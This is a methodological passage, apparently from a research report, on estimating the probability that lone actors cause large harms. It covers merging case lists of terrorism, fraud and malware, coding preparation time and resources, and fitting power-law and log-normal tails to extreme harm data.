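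Malware is the worst covered of the three, and no systematic list of malware by lone authors seems to exist. Catalogues such as Malpedia, run by a German research institute, group malicious programs into families by their code, but most families have no known author. The Cambridge Computer Crime Database lists cases since 2010 in which British authorities arrested, charged or prosecuted someone for computer crime. Combining the two sources would give some of the programs whose authors the police caught, but a program that never spread may appear in neither.

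Without even a rough count of attempts, nobody can estimate the chance that an attempt to write harmful software causes a given amount of damage. A researcher can estimate a narrower figure, such as the share of prosecuted lone authors whose programs caused at least that much damage. That figure isn't directly comparable to a rate for violent plots, because the two have different denominators.

### Merging the lists

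Hamm and Spaaij's case list gives some idea of how many cases merging can add. It shows whether each case came from an earlier list by Spaaij, another by the terrorism scholar Christopher Hewitt, or Hamm's own additions. Of the 38 people active before September 2001, Spaaij's list had 27 and Hewitt's had 17, with 14 on both, so together they had 30. Hamm's further searching added the other eight, who were mostly failures. Six of them were attempted assassination cases, a description that applies to none of the other 30.

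Before merging lists, the researcher has to apply one inclusion rule to all of them. START did this when it joined two older parts of the GTD that used different definitions. It checked the earlier incidents against the later definition and dropped those that didn't meet it, such as acts of guerrilla warfare. Combining the two parts without this check would have made a change in definition look like a change in terrorism.

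The lists also use different units of counting. Under the GTD's rules, attacks at separate places or times are separate incidents, so Breivik's attacks in Oslo and on the island count as two. Ellis and colleagues record them as one because they make one entry per perpetrator. Hamm and Spaaij also count people, and their 38 early cases cover 171 attacks. Since the reference class has one row per plan, the researcher must join some GTD incidents and split some of Hamm and Spaaij's cases. A GTD field that links the parts of a coordinated attack helps with joining incidents.

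It is safe to look for duplicates only after that. Two entries that share a date, a place and an offender's name are almost certainly the same case, but a match on only two of these should be checked against the original sources. Names alone are unreliable. For example, the man who shot two soldiers in Little Rock in 2009 appears in Hamm and Spaaij's report as both Carlos Bledsoe and Abdulhakim Mohammad. START also uses victims' names to find duplicates, which helps when nobody has identified the attacker. Like McBride and colleagues, researchers should keep the identification number from each original list in the merged row so that others can check the match.

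Two people should then decide independently whether each case qualifies, without seeing each other's answers. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each said yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

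Kappa is much more informative than simple agreement when most candidates fail the test. Suppose two coders go through 1,000 candidates. They accept the same 20, reject the same 950, and each accepts 15 that the other rejects. They agree on 97% of the candidates, but since each rejects 96.5%, chance alone would produce agreement on about 93.2%, and kappa is only 0.56. They agree on 20 of the 50 candidates that at least one coder accepts.

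Coders can do much better than this with clear rules. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* describes a study by Meloy and colleagues in which coders checked 22 European attackers for 18 warning signs. Kappa averaged 0.895 and ranged from 0.69 to 1.0. The attackers had already been chosen for study, however, and coders may agree less on whether an obscure plot belongs in the dataset.

Coders need a way to settle disagreements that doesn't depend on who argues harder. Clemmow and colleagues compared the codings of two coders, then compared the result with a third coder's, and a senior researcher resolved differences by going back to the original documents. They also ranked sources by reliability, with court transcripts at the top and personal blogs at the bottom. McBride and colleagues had two people code every case and a third recode a random 5%. The reported kappa should be the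 one calculated before any discussion, since agreement afterwards shows only that the coders reached a compromise.

Each candidate, including those rejected, needs a log entry that gives the lists it came from, the decision, the reason and the supporting evidence. McBride and colleagues report that they excluded nine people for being under 18, 22 because of an acquittal, a mistrial or dropped charges, 53 because Islamist extremism was at least part of the motive, and one who acted purely for revenge. A researcher with no interest in ideology could see from those counts that the last two rules removed 54 people who might belong in a broader class. Ellis and colleagues required positive evidence for every criterion, so they excluded cases where the number of attackers was unknown. This keeps out group attacks but also excludes some poorly reported lone ones. If the log marks such cases "unknown"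 instead of just "rejected", the researcher can add them back and see whether the estimate changes.

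## Recording time and resources for each case

For each case in the dataset, the researcher has to record how long it took and what resources the actor had, which are T and R in the target probability. The invented table had an exact value in every cell, but real sources seldom give the day someone began to prepare, and they rarely mention resources that an actor had but did not use.

### Three clocks

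Three lengths of time are easy to confuse. Preparation time ends when the harmful act starts. The duration of the act runs from its start until the harm stops, and the delay until discovery runs from the start of the act until someone else realises what is happening. A shooting lasts minutes and everyone nearby discovers it at once, so nearly all the time goes into preparation. An embezzler may start within days of having the idea and continue for decades.

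Fraud statistics show how confusing a crime's duration with its preparation time can mislead a researcher. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the newest edition of the fraud examiners' *Report to the Nations*, covers 2,402 cases. Frauds detected within six months had a median loss of $40,000, and those that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1,115,000. These durations measure how long the thefts went on before someone noticed, and even the longest frauds may have taken little preparation. A researcher who recorded the durations as preparation time would wrongly conclude that longer planning makes a fraud almost 28 times as costly.

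The total harm can also mislead when the question is about a fixed amount of time. In ACFE's data, the median loss for a fraudster acting alone was $55,000 and the median duration was 12 months, or about $4,600 a month. The monthly figure is a much better guide than the total to what a lone fraudster can do in 30 days from start to finish. For long-running acts, it is worth recording the harm at several dates, where the sources allow it, as well as the final total.

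A case may need two discovery dates, one for the act and one for the person responsible. Kaczynski's attacks were public as they happened, but the FBI did not arrest him until April 1996, almost 18 years after the first. Long delays also imply that some cases remain undiscovered.

### Dating the preparation

Schuurman and colleagues tried to date every stage of their 55 lone actors' preparations. Sources sometimes gave an exact day but more often gave only a rough time, such as "approximately a month before the attack" or "between 6 and 12 months" before it. The researchers measured time in months, recorded shorter periods as fractions of a month, and always used the earliest likely date, so "between 6 and 12 months" became 12. When sources conflicted, they considered first which version appeared most often, then how trustworthy each source was.

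A fixed rule stops coders from picking whichever date suits their theory, but this one always errs towards longer preparation. The error also varies between cases. Investigators reconstruct a famous attack almost day by day, while an obscure plot may get two paragraphs in a local newspaper and a start date of "last year". Because obscure cases are mostly failures, the rule could make failed attempts seem to have taken longer to prepare than successful ones even if there were no real difference. Counting how often a version appears also has a weakness, because news outlets copy one another. Schuurman and colleagues call their chart of average timings only "suggestive", which seems right.

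It is better to record both the earliest and the latest plausible start and run the estimate twice. Suppose the source for case 4 in the invented table had given "two to eight weeks" instead of 20 days. With a limit of 30 days, using the latest start keeps the case in the class, and the low-resource estimate stays at one in five. Using the earliest start removes the case, and the estimate falls to zero in four. Readers should know that the estimate depends on how that phrase is interpreted.

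Coders also have to agree on what counts as the first act of preparation. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) used mostly police files to examine 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. It timed planning and preparing separately. Planning began with the decision to use violence and included private thought, whereas preparing meant only obtaining the means. Of the shooters, 77% planned for a week or longer, but only 46% prepared for that long.

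Both percentages leave out the shooters whose timing nobody could establish. The 77% for planning is 26 of 34 shooters, and the 46% for preparing is 21 of 46. If all the unknown cases involved less than a week of planning, 41% of the 63 shooters planned for at least a week, and if all involved a week or more, 87% did. The same calculation for preparing gives a range of 33% to 60%. Silver and colleagues also left out shootings that looked like spontaneous reactions, such as fights that escalated, so even these ranges are probably too high for shooters in general.

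Preparation time as defined here falls between the two FBI measures. A visit to inspect the target counts as the start of preparation because it is a concrete act, although the FBI would count it as planning. A private decision does not count, because it usually can't be dated. About a third of the shooters (35%) already owned a firearm that they did not appear to have acquired for the attack. For them, the researcher should record the firearm as equipment they already had and accept that the preparation time may be close to zero.

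Preparation for a stopped attempt has no end date, because the harmful act never started. If the police arrest someone on day 40, the attack might have been a week or a year away. The researcher should enter 40 days and mark the preparation as interrupted (statisticians call such a value "censored"). Without the mark, a slow plot caught early would look like a quick one that failed.

### How long plots take

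The largest body of timing data comes from the American Terrorism Study, a database of US federal terrorism cases. *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2021) reports that the database held 563 completed, failed or foiled incidents from 1980 to 2016 and 4,305 acts that came before them. The researchers could tie specific acts of preparation to 404 of the incidents. They had dates for both the preparation and the actual or planned incident in only 272 cases, fewer than half of the 563.

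Half the cases are lost because their planning length is unknown, but this probably doesn't distort the outcomes much. About 45% of the incidents with a known planning length failed, compared with 42% of the 550 whose outcomes Smith and colleagues report. We can't check in the same way whether the lost cases took longer or shorter to plan, because their planning lengths were never recorded.

The median planning cycle was 108 days and the mean was about 310. The longest lasted 2,438 days, more than six and a half years, and a few such plots pull the mean far above the median. These figures may be too low, because Smith and colleagues counted an act as preparation only when they could link it to a particular incident, and they left out a separate category of doubtful acts. This rule biases the figures in the opposite direction to Schuurman's, so comparing the two datasets month for month would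 be unwise.

| Planning length | Single actors | Two or three people | Four or more people | Share that failed, groups of all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 days | 18.6% | 31.4% | 22.5% | 24.3% |
| 21 to 95 days | 37.1% | 22.5% | 13.8% | 50.7% |
| 96 to 285 days | 21.6% | 19.6% | 32.5% | 52.1% |
| 286 days or more | 22.7% | 26.5% | 31.3% | 53.2% |

The percentages for single actors correspond to 97 incidents. More than half took 95 days or less to plan, so the median for single actors must lie between 21 and 95 days, below the median of 108 days for all incidents. Pairs and trios were more likely than single actors to finish planning within 20 days. Environmental extremists help explain this difference, because they usually worked in small groups and planned half of their attacks in 20 days or less.

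Not all of the 97 would qualify for a single-actor class. In 29% of the single-actor incidents for which Smith and colleagues had information on meetings, the actor met someone during the preparation, either an undercover officer or a person who did not know what the meeting was for. The cases with undercover officers are stings and belong outside the main estimate. The database also includes only people whom federal prosecutors charged, so it is likely to be missing some of the most destructive single actors, because they died at the scene.

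Of the acts of preparation recorded in the year before an incident, 44% took place in the last month and 67% in the last 90 days. Someone with a 300-day planning cycle may have done very little for most of it, so effort hours need a separate column wherever the sources support one.

### More harm or more arrests

Plots with short planning periods failed about half as often as the rest. The failure rate rises only once, after about three weeks of planning, and then stays almost level, so the difference is not good evidence that every extra week gives the police another chance.

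If every plot faced the same chance of being stopped on each day of its preparation, and half of the two-month plots failed, then about 97% of the ten-month plots would fail, because each would have to survive five two-month periods and 0.5⁵ is about 0.03. The actual failure rate for plots of 286 days or more was 53%. Either the risk of being stopped comes mainly from a few exposed steps that short and long plots share, or people who plan for a long time are more careful.

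Much of the initial rise also reflects the type of weapon involved. Smith and colleagues graded incidents by weapon type, and only 21% of those with the least sophisticated weapons failed, compared with about half of the others. Three quarters of the incidents in the shortest band used the least sophisticated weapons. If weapon type alone determined the outcome, the mix of weapons in each band would produce failure rates of roughly 28%, 41%, 41% and 46%. That accounts for about half of the gap between the shortest band and the others. Some of the remainder may have little to do with the plotter's choices, since an undercover operation can prolong a plot while officers gather evidence and then end it with an arrest.

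These data can't show whether longer preparation leads to more arrests, because the failures include attacks that went wrong as well as plots that police stopped. They also can't show whether longer preparation leads to more harm, because Smith and colleagues recorded whether an attack succeeded, fully or in part, but did not compare the number of casualties across planning lengths.

Plots lasting up to 20 days succeeded 75.7% of the time, and those lasting 286 days or more succeeded 46.8% of the time. If failures do no harm, the average harm per attempt is the same in both groups when a successful long-planned attack does about 1.6 times as much damage as a successful quick one. Because harm varies so much between attacks, a ratio of 1.6 would not be surprising, and long preparation may well be more dangerous on average despite failing more often. For a very high threshold h, the success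 rate may hardly matter, because an improvised attack with a simple weapon will seldom reach the threshold. To test this, a researcher would need to add a harm column to data like these and compare long and short preparation among actors with similar resources.

### What attacks cost

The four resource entries cover money, skill, equipment and access. The money entry should show both what the actor spent and what they could have spent. The skill entry covers training and relevant experience. The equipment entry lists what the actor already owned separately from what they obtained for the act. The access entry includes how long the actor had held the position that gave them access.

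All four should describe the actor at the start of preparation, because the target probability concerns what someone with given means can do in a given time. If a person with no savings works for a year to pay for an attack, the resource level is low and the year counts as preparation. Ideally, the coder should not know how the case ended. A coder who knows that a program disabled thousands of computers will be inclined to rate its author as brilliant, which will exaggerate the link between ability and harm.

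Researchers have studied money more closely than any other resource, and attackers have needed surprisingly little of it. Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, examined 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe. Half of them paid for everything themselves, most commonly from the members' salaries and savings. FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute that published the study, estimates that three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. Most of these plots probably involved several people, but smaller operations had similarly low costs. Reimer and Redhead (2021), in *A New Normal*, report that among the Islamist attacks in Oftedal's data that individuals or small cells started on their own initiative, 80% cost less than $10,000.

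Reimer and Redhead also reviewed 106 European cases from 2015 to 2020 and found that the money again came mainly from wages, loans and state benefits, with some from crime. They could not say how common each source was, because too little information is public. RUSI's *Lone-Actor and Small Cell Terrorist Attacks*, an earlier study of 63 plots in Britain and France, found that attackers could often rely on their own funds because the attacks were simple. Only 13% of the lone actors that Schuurman and colleagues studied took steps to raise money beyond their existing income, although there was no information for another 29%.

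If nearly everyone in a dataset had a few thousand dollars to spend, money cannot explain why a few of them killed dozens of people and most killed nobody. Larger sums might still matter a great deal. Hardly any lone attacker on record had $10 million, and data on cheap attacks provide no evidence about what someone with that much money could do.

### Why access often matters more

Cases differ much more in access than in money, and the harm varies with access. In ACFE's data, the median loss was $50,000 when the fraudster was an ordinary employee, $125,000 for a manager, and $475,000 for an owner or executive. None of these people needed their own capital, because they already had access to the money they stole.

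The typical executive's fraud lasted 23 months, compared with eight for an employee's, or about 2.9 times as long. It also cost about $20,700 a month, compared with $6,300, or 3.3 times as much. Multiplied together, these two ratios account for the whole difference in total loss, which is about 9.5 times. High access seems to both let people take more at once and keep others from noticing.

The comparison may overstate the effect of access. The figures by position include frauds with several perpetrators, which cause larger losses (a median of $324,000 for three or more), and executives may have had accomplices more often. Senior people also tend to be older and more experienced, so skill may explain some of the difference. A researcher with the original cases could check for both problems by comparing only people who acted alone and had similar experience.

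In violent cases, access can replace preparation. Silver and colleagues found that 73% of the shooters they studied had a known connection to the place they attacked, often a current or former workplace or school. Few shooters researched the site or watched their target beforehand, but those with no connection to the site were significantly more likely to do so. The others had probably already learned what they needed from daily life. If a dataset doesn't record access, an insider's two days of preparation will look like enough for anyone.

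Access usually takes years to acquire. ACFE's median loss was $50,000 for people who had worked for the organisation for less than a year and $200,000 for those who had worked there for more than ten years. If someone joined a bank in order to rob it, those years count under T, because they were preparing from the day they applied. If they joined for ordinary reasons and turned to fraud later, the years go into the entries for skill and access.

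### Three sample records

The table below shows the completed form for three well-known cases. Jérôme Kerviel was a trader at the French bank Société Générale who secretly took enormous positions. Robert Tappan Morris was an American graduate student who released a self-spreading program, the Morris worm, in November 1988. Rita Crundwell was the comptroller of the small city of Dixon, Illinois, and stole from it for more than two decades.

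| | Kerviel | Morris | Crundwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | none recorded | 2 to 32 days | unknown, probably short |
| Duration of the act | 2 to 3 years, ending January 2008 | a few days | 21 years, ending April 2012 |
| Delay until discovery | 2 to 3 years | hours | almost 21 years |
| Own money | none needed | almost none | none needed |
| Skill | finance degree, several years in the bank's support staff | graduate student in computer science | long experience of the city's bookkeeping |
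| Equipment | the bank's trading systems | university computers | an ordinary office |
| Access | a trader's account, backed by the bank's credit | student accounts on a network | control of the city's bank accounts |
| Harm | €4.9 billion | $100,000 to $10 million | $53.7 million |

Kerviel joined the bank in 2000 and began taking unauthorised positions in 2005. There is no good evidence that he took the job for that purpose, so the years in between count as skill and access. His team shared a limit of €125 million, but by January 2008 his positions had reached about €50 billion, some 400 times as much. The record should contain both his access on paper and his access in practice, since the limit alone would make the loss look impossible.

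Kerviel's loss depended heavily on when the bank discovered his hidden trades. At the end of 2007, they were about €1.5 billion in profit. He built up the losing positions in the first weeks of January 2008, and the bank lost €6.4 billion on them, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the earlier gains. If the bank had discovered the trades on 31 December, a researcher would have recorded two or three years of the same conduct and no financial harm. Kerviel has always maintained that his superiors knew. The courts convicted only him, although an appeals court later cut the damages he owed to €1 million because the bank's own controls had failed. If he is right, he was not a single actor throughout, so the case needs a note that his status is disputed.

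The range of 2 to 32 days for Morris comes from a single vague date. The appeals court that upheld his conviction wrote that he began work on the program in October 1988, and he released it on 2 November. The earliest-date rule gives 32 days, just outside a 30-day limit. The 2-day figure assumes that he started on 31 October, which is hard to believe, but a start after the first few days of October would bring him inside the limit. Damage estimates fall on both sides of a $1 million threshold, so the case could count as a success or a failure. System administrators noticed the program within hours, and the press named Morris three days after its release.

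Crundwell opened the bank account she used for the thefts in December 1990. How long she had been thinking about it is unknown, so the researcher should enter "unknown" rather than zero, which would mean she hadn't thought about it beforehand. A colleague came across the account in the autumn of 2011 while Crundwell was away, and the city told the FBI. The FBI let her carry on until April 2012 while it built a case, so the act lasted longer than the delay until discovery.

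Her total was nearly a thousand times ACFE's median for a fraudster acting alone. Her fraud lasted about 21 times as long as the typical lone fraudster's, and she took about 46 times as much per month, roughly $210,000 compared with $4,600. The larger part of the difference therefore came from the rate at which she could take money, which depended on her control of the accounts. Recording only "21 years" would hide this and make the total look like the result of extraordinary patience.

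## Estimating how often the largest harms occur

Very few single actors have caused $1 billion in losses or killed a thousand people, so counting cases can't give the target probability at those levels. The usual remedy is to fit a curve to the largest harms on record and extend it to larger ones, although it is often impossible to tell from the data which curve to use.

### How quickly large harms become rarer

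The most common choice is a power law. Above some threshold u, it gives the chance that a harm X reaches any larger amount x:

P(X ≥ x | X ≥ u) = (x / u)^−(α − 1)

The tail exponent α determines how quickly large harms become rarer. If α is 2.4, one in 25 of the cases above the threshold reaches ten times the threshold, and about one in 630 reaches 100 times. If α is 1.7, the figures are one in five and one in 25. The hypothetical set of 781 acts, in which acts became five times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, has an α of about 1.7.

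The target probability also needs the share of attempts that reach the threshold at all:

P(H ≥ h | attempt) = P(H ≥ u | attempt) × (h / u)^−(α − 1)

The share comes from counting all attempts, including failures, and only the rest comes from the curve.

Averages are unreliable when α is low. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that a power law has an infinite mean when α is 2 or less, and an infinite variance when α is 3 or less. When α is exactly 2, cases ten times as harmful are ten times as rare, so each tenfold increase in harm adds the same amount to the total, without end. The cutoff for the variance is higher because the variance depends on the square of the harm, which grows a hundredfold with each tenfold increase. Any real collection of cases has a finite average, but when α is 2 or less, that average tends to keep climbing as new cases arrive. When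 α is above 2, the mean for cases above the threshold u is u(α − 1)/(α − 2). With a threshold of ten deaths, the mean is 35 deaths if α is 2.4 and 110 if α is 2.1.

Clauset and Woodard's *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* mentions infinite variance only for α below 2, where the mean is also infinite, but the variance is infinite for any α below 3. Their estimate for terrorism is 2.4, so the mean number of deaths is finite but the variance is infinite.

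### Fitting the curve

A power law forms a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, so researchers have often estimated its exponent, α, from the slope of that line. This estimate can be very inaccurate. When Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with an α of 2.5, fitting a straight line to their histogram gave 2.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) recommend a different procedure in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*.

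The first step is to choose a threshold and fit the curve only to cases above it. If the threshold is too low, the fit includes ordinary cases that don't follow the curve, which biases α, while a threshold that is too high discards useful data. Clauset and colleagues try each possible threshold, fit a curve above it, and measure the largest gap between the fitted cumulative distribution and the real one. They keep the threshold with the smallest gap. In their tests on artificial data, this worked well when about 1,000 or more cases lay above the threshold. The largest list of lone-actor attacks has only 923 attacks, most of which killed nobody.

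With the threshold fixed, the researcher estimates α by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed harms most probable. For n cases above the threshold, with harms x₁ to xₙ, the estimate and its standard error are

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / u)

standard error = (α − 1) / √n

For whole numbers such as deaths, using u − ½ in place of u in the first formula gives a good approximation.

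Suppose five frauds exceed a threshold of $1 million, with losses of $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2.2 million, $4 million and $15 million. The natural logarithms of the losses divided by the threshold add up to 5.47, so α is 1 + 5/5.47, or about 1.91, with a standard error of 0.41. Without the $15 million fraud, α would be 2.45. The estimated chance that a fraud above $1 million reaches $100 million would fall from about 1.5% to 0.13%, and the estimated mean loss would change from infinite to finite. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 cases for a reliable α. If α is 2.4, the standard error is about 0.2 with 50 cases and 0.1 with 200.

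The formula for the standard error assumes that the threshold is correct. To account for uncertainty about the threshold too, the researcher can use the bootstrap. A computer draws cases at random from the collection, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new collection of the same size. Some cases will appear more than once and others will be missing. The computer then chooses a threshold and estimates α again for the new collection. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the estimates shows how much the result depends on which cases happened to occur.

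Researchers can fit a power law to any data, so they also have to check whether it fits well and whether another curve fits as well or better. For the first check, Clauset and colleagues generate artificial datasets from the fitted curve and reject the power law if no more than 10% of them lie further from their own best fit than the real data lie from theirs. For the second, they calculate how probable each curve makes the data and take the logarithm of the ratio. If the result is too far from zero to be chance, a positive value favours the power law and a negative value favours the other curve.

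The main alternative to a power law is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. The two can look almost the same over a limited range, but the log-normal's probabilities fall faster for the largest harms. In tests with samples of 100 or fewer, the first check typically failed to reject the power law even when the data came from a log-normal or an exponential distribution. A good fit to a few dozen cases is therefore weak evidence for a power law.

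### An attack the size of September 11

Clauset and Woodard applied these steps to the 13,274 deadly terrorist events in their data to estimate the chance of at least one event killing 2,749 or more people, the toll they used for the September 11 attacks in New York. They left that event out when fitting the curve. The best threshold was ten deaths, which 994 events reached, and α was 2.4 ± 0.1.

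A simple version takes only a few lines. The New York attacks killed 274.9 times as many people as the threshold, so the chance that an event above the threshold would be at least as deadly is

274.9^−1.4 ≈ 0.000385, or about one in 2,600

Among 994 such events, the expected number is 994 × 0.000385, or about 0.38. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^−0.38 ≈ 0.32

The result is sensitive to α. It is 49% with an α of 2.3 and 20% with an α of 2.5. It also depends on leaving out smaller events. When Clauset and Woodard applied the same α to all deadly events, including those that killed one person, the result fell to 18%. Under that curve, 4.0% of deadly events would kill ten or more people, but the actual share was 7.5%.

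Their full analysis used 10,000 resamples for each curve. The stretched exponential in the table is another alternative that eventually falls faster than a power law.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such event, 1968 to 2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Power law, threshold fixed at ten deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
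| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The published range of 11% to 35% comes from the middle column. It reflects the differences between the curves but leaves out most of the uncertainty within each one. The curves' intervals together run from 6% to 67%. Using a second source, the Global Terrorism Database, Clauset and Woodard obtained 53%, with an interval of 12% to 85%.

The log-normal fit the data slightly better than the power law, and the power law slightly better than the stretched exponential, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, had rejected the log-normal for similar data, so the result depends on the test as well as the data. Using the log-normal instead of the power law with a fixed threshold cuts the estimate by almost two thirds, and the gap would be wider for even larger attacks.

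### The critics and the reply

The journal published six comments on the paper, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Several argued that the threshold was too low. Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, whose extra parameter lets the tail bend downwards or stop at a maximum. They estimated the chance of an event the size of September 11 at 9% with a threshold of ten deaths, 1% with a threshold of 50, and practically zero with a threshold of 100. They thought the higher thresholds fitted better and doubted that all 853 events with more than ten deaths were comparable to September 11. As an analogy, they pointed out that ordinary thunderstorms are a poor guide to extreme rainfall in the southern United States, because most of it comes from tropical storms.

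This objection has merit, but only 33 events lay above Reich and Porter's highest threshold. The curve fitted to those events implied a maximum attack size, although the 90% interval for its shape also included curves with no maximum. Thirty-three events are too few to show that an attack as large as the one in question was close to impossible. Reich and Porter also acknowledge that the power-law estimate is much less sensitive to the choice of threshold than their own.

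Mohler (2013) showed that the method for choosing the threshold can accept a curve that fits the largest events poorly, because the largest gap between the curve and the data usually lies among mid-sized events. When he let the slope change at 80 deaths for one type of weapon, the estimated chance of an event the size of September 11 fell from 37% to about 4%. However, he chose the 80-death cutoff by eye, and only 43 events lay above it.

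He also asked whether the curve's predictions for larger events were believable. With an α of 2.4, there is a 5% chance that the deadliest of 994 events kills about 12,000 people or more, and a 1% chance that it kills about 37,000 or more. If attacks with simple weapons could never kill that many, a single power law cannot describe all attacks. The same check is useful for single actors, because a fitted curve may predict harms that nobody with the recorded resources could cause.

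Schoenberg (2013) suggested a tapered version of the power law, which eventually falls off exponentially and might make September 11 an outlier after all. He also pointed out that a good fit does not show that the events are independent. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the resampling on artificial data where they knew the right answer. The 90% intervals contained that answer about 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. The real uncertainty may therefore be even greater than the table's intervals indicate.

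White (2013) questioned how well history can predict rare human acts. A forecaster in 1864 relying on the record would have expected no assassinations of US presidents over the next 40 years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 using the previous 40 years would have expected about five in the twentieth century, when only one occurred.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that flexible curves risk fitting noise, especially when a higher threshold leaves fewer events. They also admitted that there is no settled statistical method for comparing fits with different thresholds, because each fit uses a different number of events. They gave some priority to the power law because it was the only one of these curves with a published explanation of how terrorism could produce it.

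That last argument does not apply to single actors. For example, *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) derives an α of 2.5 from a model in which terrorist cells merge and break apart over time, but a person acting alone is not part of a cell. For single actors, there is no comparable reason to prefer the power law to the log-normal, and a researcher should report both.

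### Upper limits on harm

The mean can't be infinite when harm has a limit. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) studies 565 wars and other episodes of mass violence over about 2,000 years. A standard fit to the deaths corresponds to an α of about 1.7, which implies an infinite mean, even though no war can kill more people than are alive.

They dealt with this by stretching the scale. If L is the lowest harm in the analysis and H is the maximum possible, they replace each harm Y with

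Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

Z is almost equal to Y when Y is small compared with H, and goes to infinity as Y approaches H. The researcher can therefore fit an ordinary unbounded tail to Z and convert the results back to deaths. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) present this as a general method in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*. They prefer it to cutting the curve off at H because the change of scale is smooth.

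For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, adjusted to today's population, Cirillo and Taleb estimated a mean of 36.9 million deaths, about twice the average of 17.7 million in the data. The plain average was too low because no war in the record came near the limit of 7.2 billion deaths. Raising that limit to 9 billion increased the estimated mean only to 40.4 million.

The upper limit on losses is much harder to set for single actors. Suppose losses above $1 million follow a power law with an α of 1.7, simply cut off at the limit. The mean is about $16 million with a limit of $1 billion and about $71 million with a limit of $100 billion, although the data are the same. The chance that a loss above $1 million reaches $100 million changes much less, from 3.2% to 3.9%. It is therefore safer to report the probability of reaching a level well below the limit than to report an average.

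The most harm an actor can cause often depends on their access. A city comptroller can't steal more than the city has or can borrow, but if a bank's controls fail, a trader can lose far more than their official trading limit, as Kerviel did. A single limit for everyone would therefore be too high for most actors, and limits based on formal permissions would be too low for some.

### What exists for single actors

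Clauset and Woodard's data include attacks by groups and by individuals, and a large organisation carried out the September 11 attacks. Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, fitted separate curves to 273 armed conflicts and 60 terrorist organisations. For the conflicts, the median α was 2.5, and 95% of the values fell between 1.6 and 4.0. Power laws fitted to one third of the conflicts also predicted the mix of event sizes in the rest better than log-normals did. This is better evidence for power laws than a good fit to past data, but it concerns organised groups that fought or attacked repeatedly. Most lone attackers strike once, so a researcher must pool attacks by many people who may have little in common.

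No one appears to have published a tail fit for lone-actor terrorism as a separate category. Mass shootings are the closest substitute, since one person carries out most of them. *Estimating the Global Prevalence of Mass Public Shootings* reports that their severity generally follows a heavy-tailed distribution. *Are U.S.A. School Shootings Black Swans?* fits a power law to deaths in American school shootings from 1900 to 2023 and finds that two of the largest are outliers even under that fit. But some school shootings had two attackers, and death counts don't measure preparation time or resources.

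A list of lone-actor attacks would allow a rough check on whether the exponent for terrorism as a whole also applies to lone actors. With an α of 2.4, about 4% of attacks that kill at least ten people should kill at least 100. If a list of 100 lone-actor attacks with ten or more deaths included none that killed at least 100, the tail for lone actors would probably be thinner, because the chance of that result with an α of 2.4 is under 2%.

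Cyber losses have received more attention, but the available fits don't separate lone attackers from gangs and states.

- *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds a tail so heavy that the mean loss is infinite.
- *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) fits the damages in complaints to the French gendarmerie. Its researchers checked the amounts above €40,000 by hand, a sensible precaution when a few typing errors could change α.
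- *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) measures breaches by the number of records exposed. Its exponent is α − 1 in the notation used here, so its results correspond to an α of 1.6 to 1.7 before 2007 and 1.3 to 1.4 after 2015. A log-normal and a power law with an upper limit fit equally well.

There also seems to be no published fit for fraud or hidden trading losses that is limited to single actors. A researcher would have to fit the collected cases, and the estimate of α will be too low if small cases are missing more often than large ones. Exponents from group terrorism or from cyber losses in general are reasonable comparisons, but they can't substitute for this fit.

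### Letting the tail vary with time and resources

A single curve for all actors can't answer the original question, which concerns an actor with a given preparation time t and resource level r. Both parts of the estimate may depend on them:

P(H ≥ h | attempt, t, r) = s(t, r) × (h / u)^−(α(t, r) − 1)

Here s is the share of attempts that reach the threshold u. If privileged access doubles s, it doubles the probability of reaching any level of harm above u. If access instead lowers α from 2.4 to 2.0, the effect grows with the level of harm, making the probability about 6 times as high at 100u and 16 times as high at 1,000u. A researcher who lets only s vary could therefore badly underestimate how much access raises the probability of the largest harms.

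Dividing the cases into cells and fitting a curve to each soon leaves too few cases per cell. Three bands of preparation time and two levels each of money, skill, equipment and access make 48 cells, so a collection with 120 cases above the threshold would average 2.5 per cell. Even with ten cases in a cell, the standard error would be about 0.44 if α is 2.4. As α rises from one standard error below that value to one above, the estimated chance of reaching 100 times the threshold falls from about one in 80 to one in 4,800. To estimate α to within 0.1 in every cell, the researcher would need more than 9,000 cases above the threshold.

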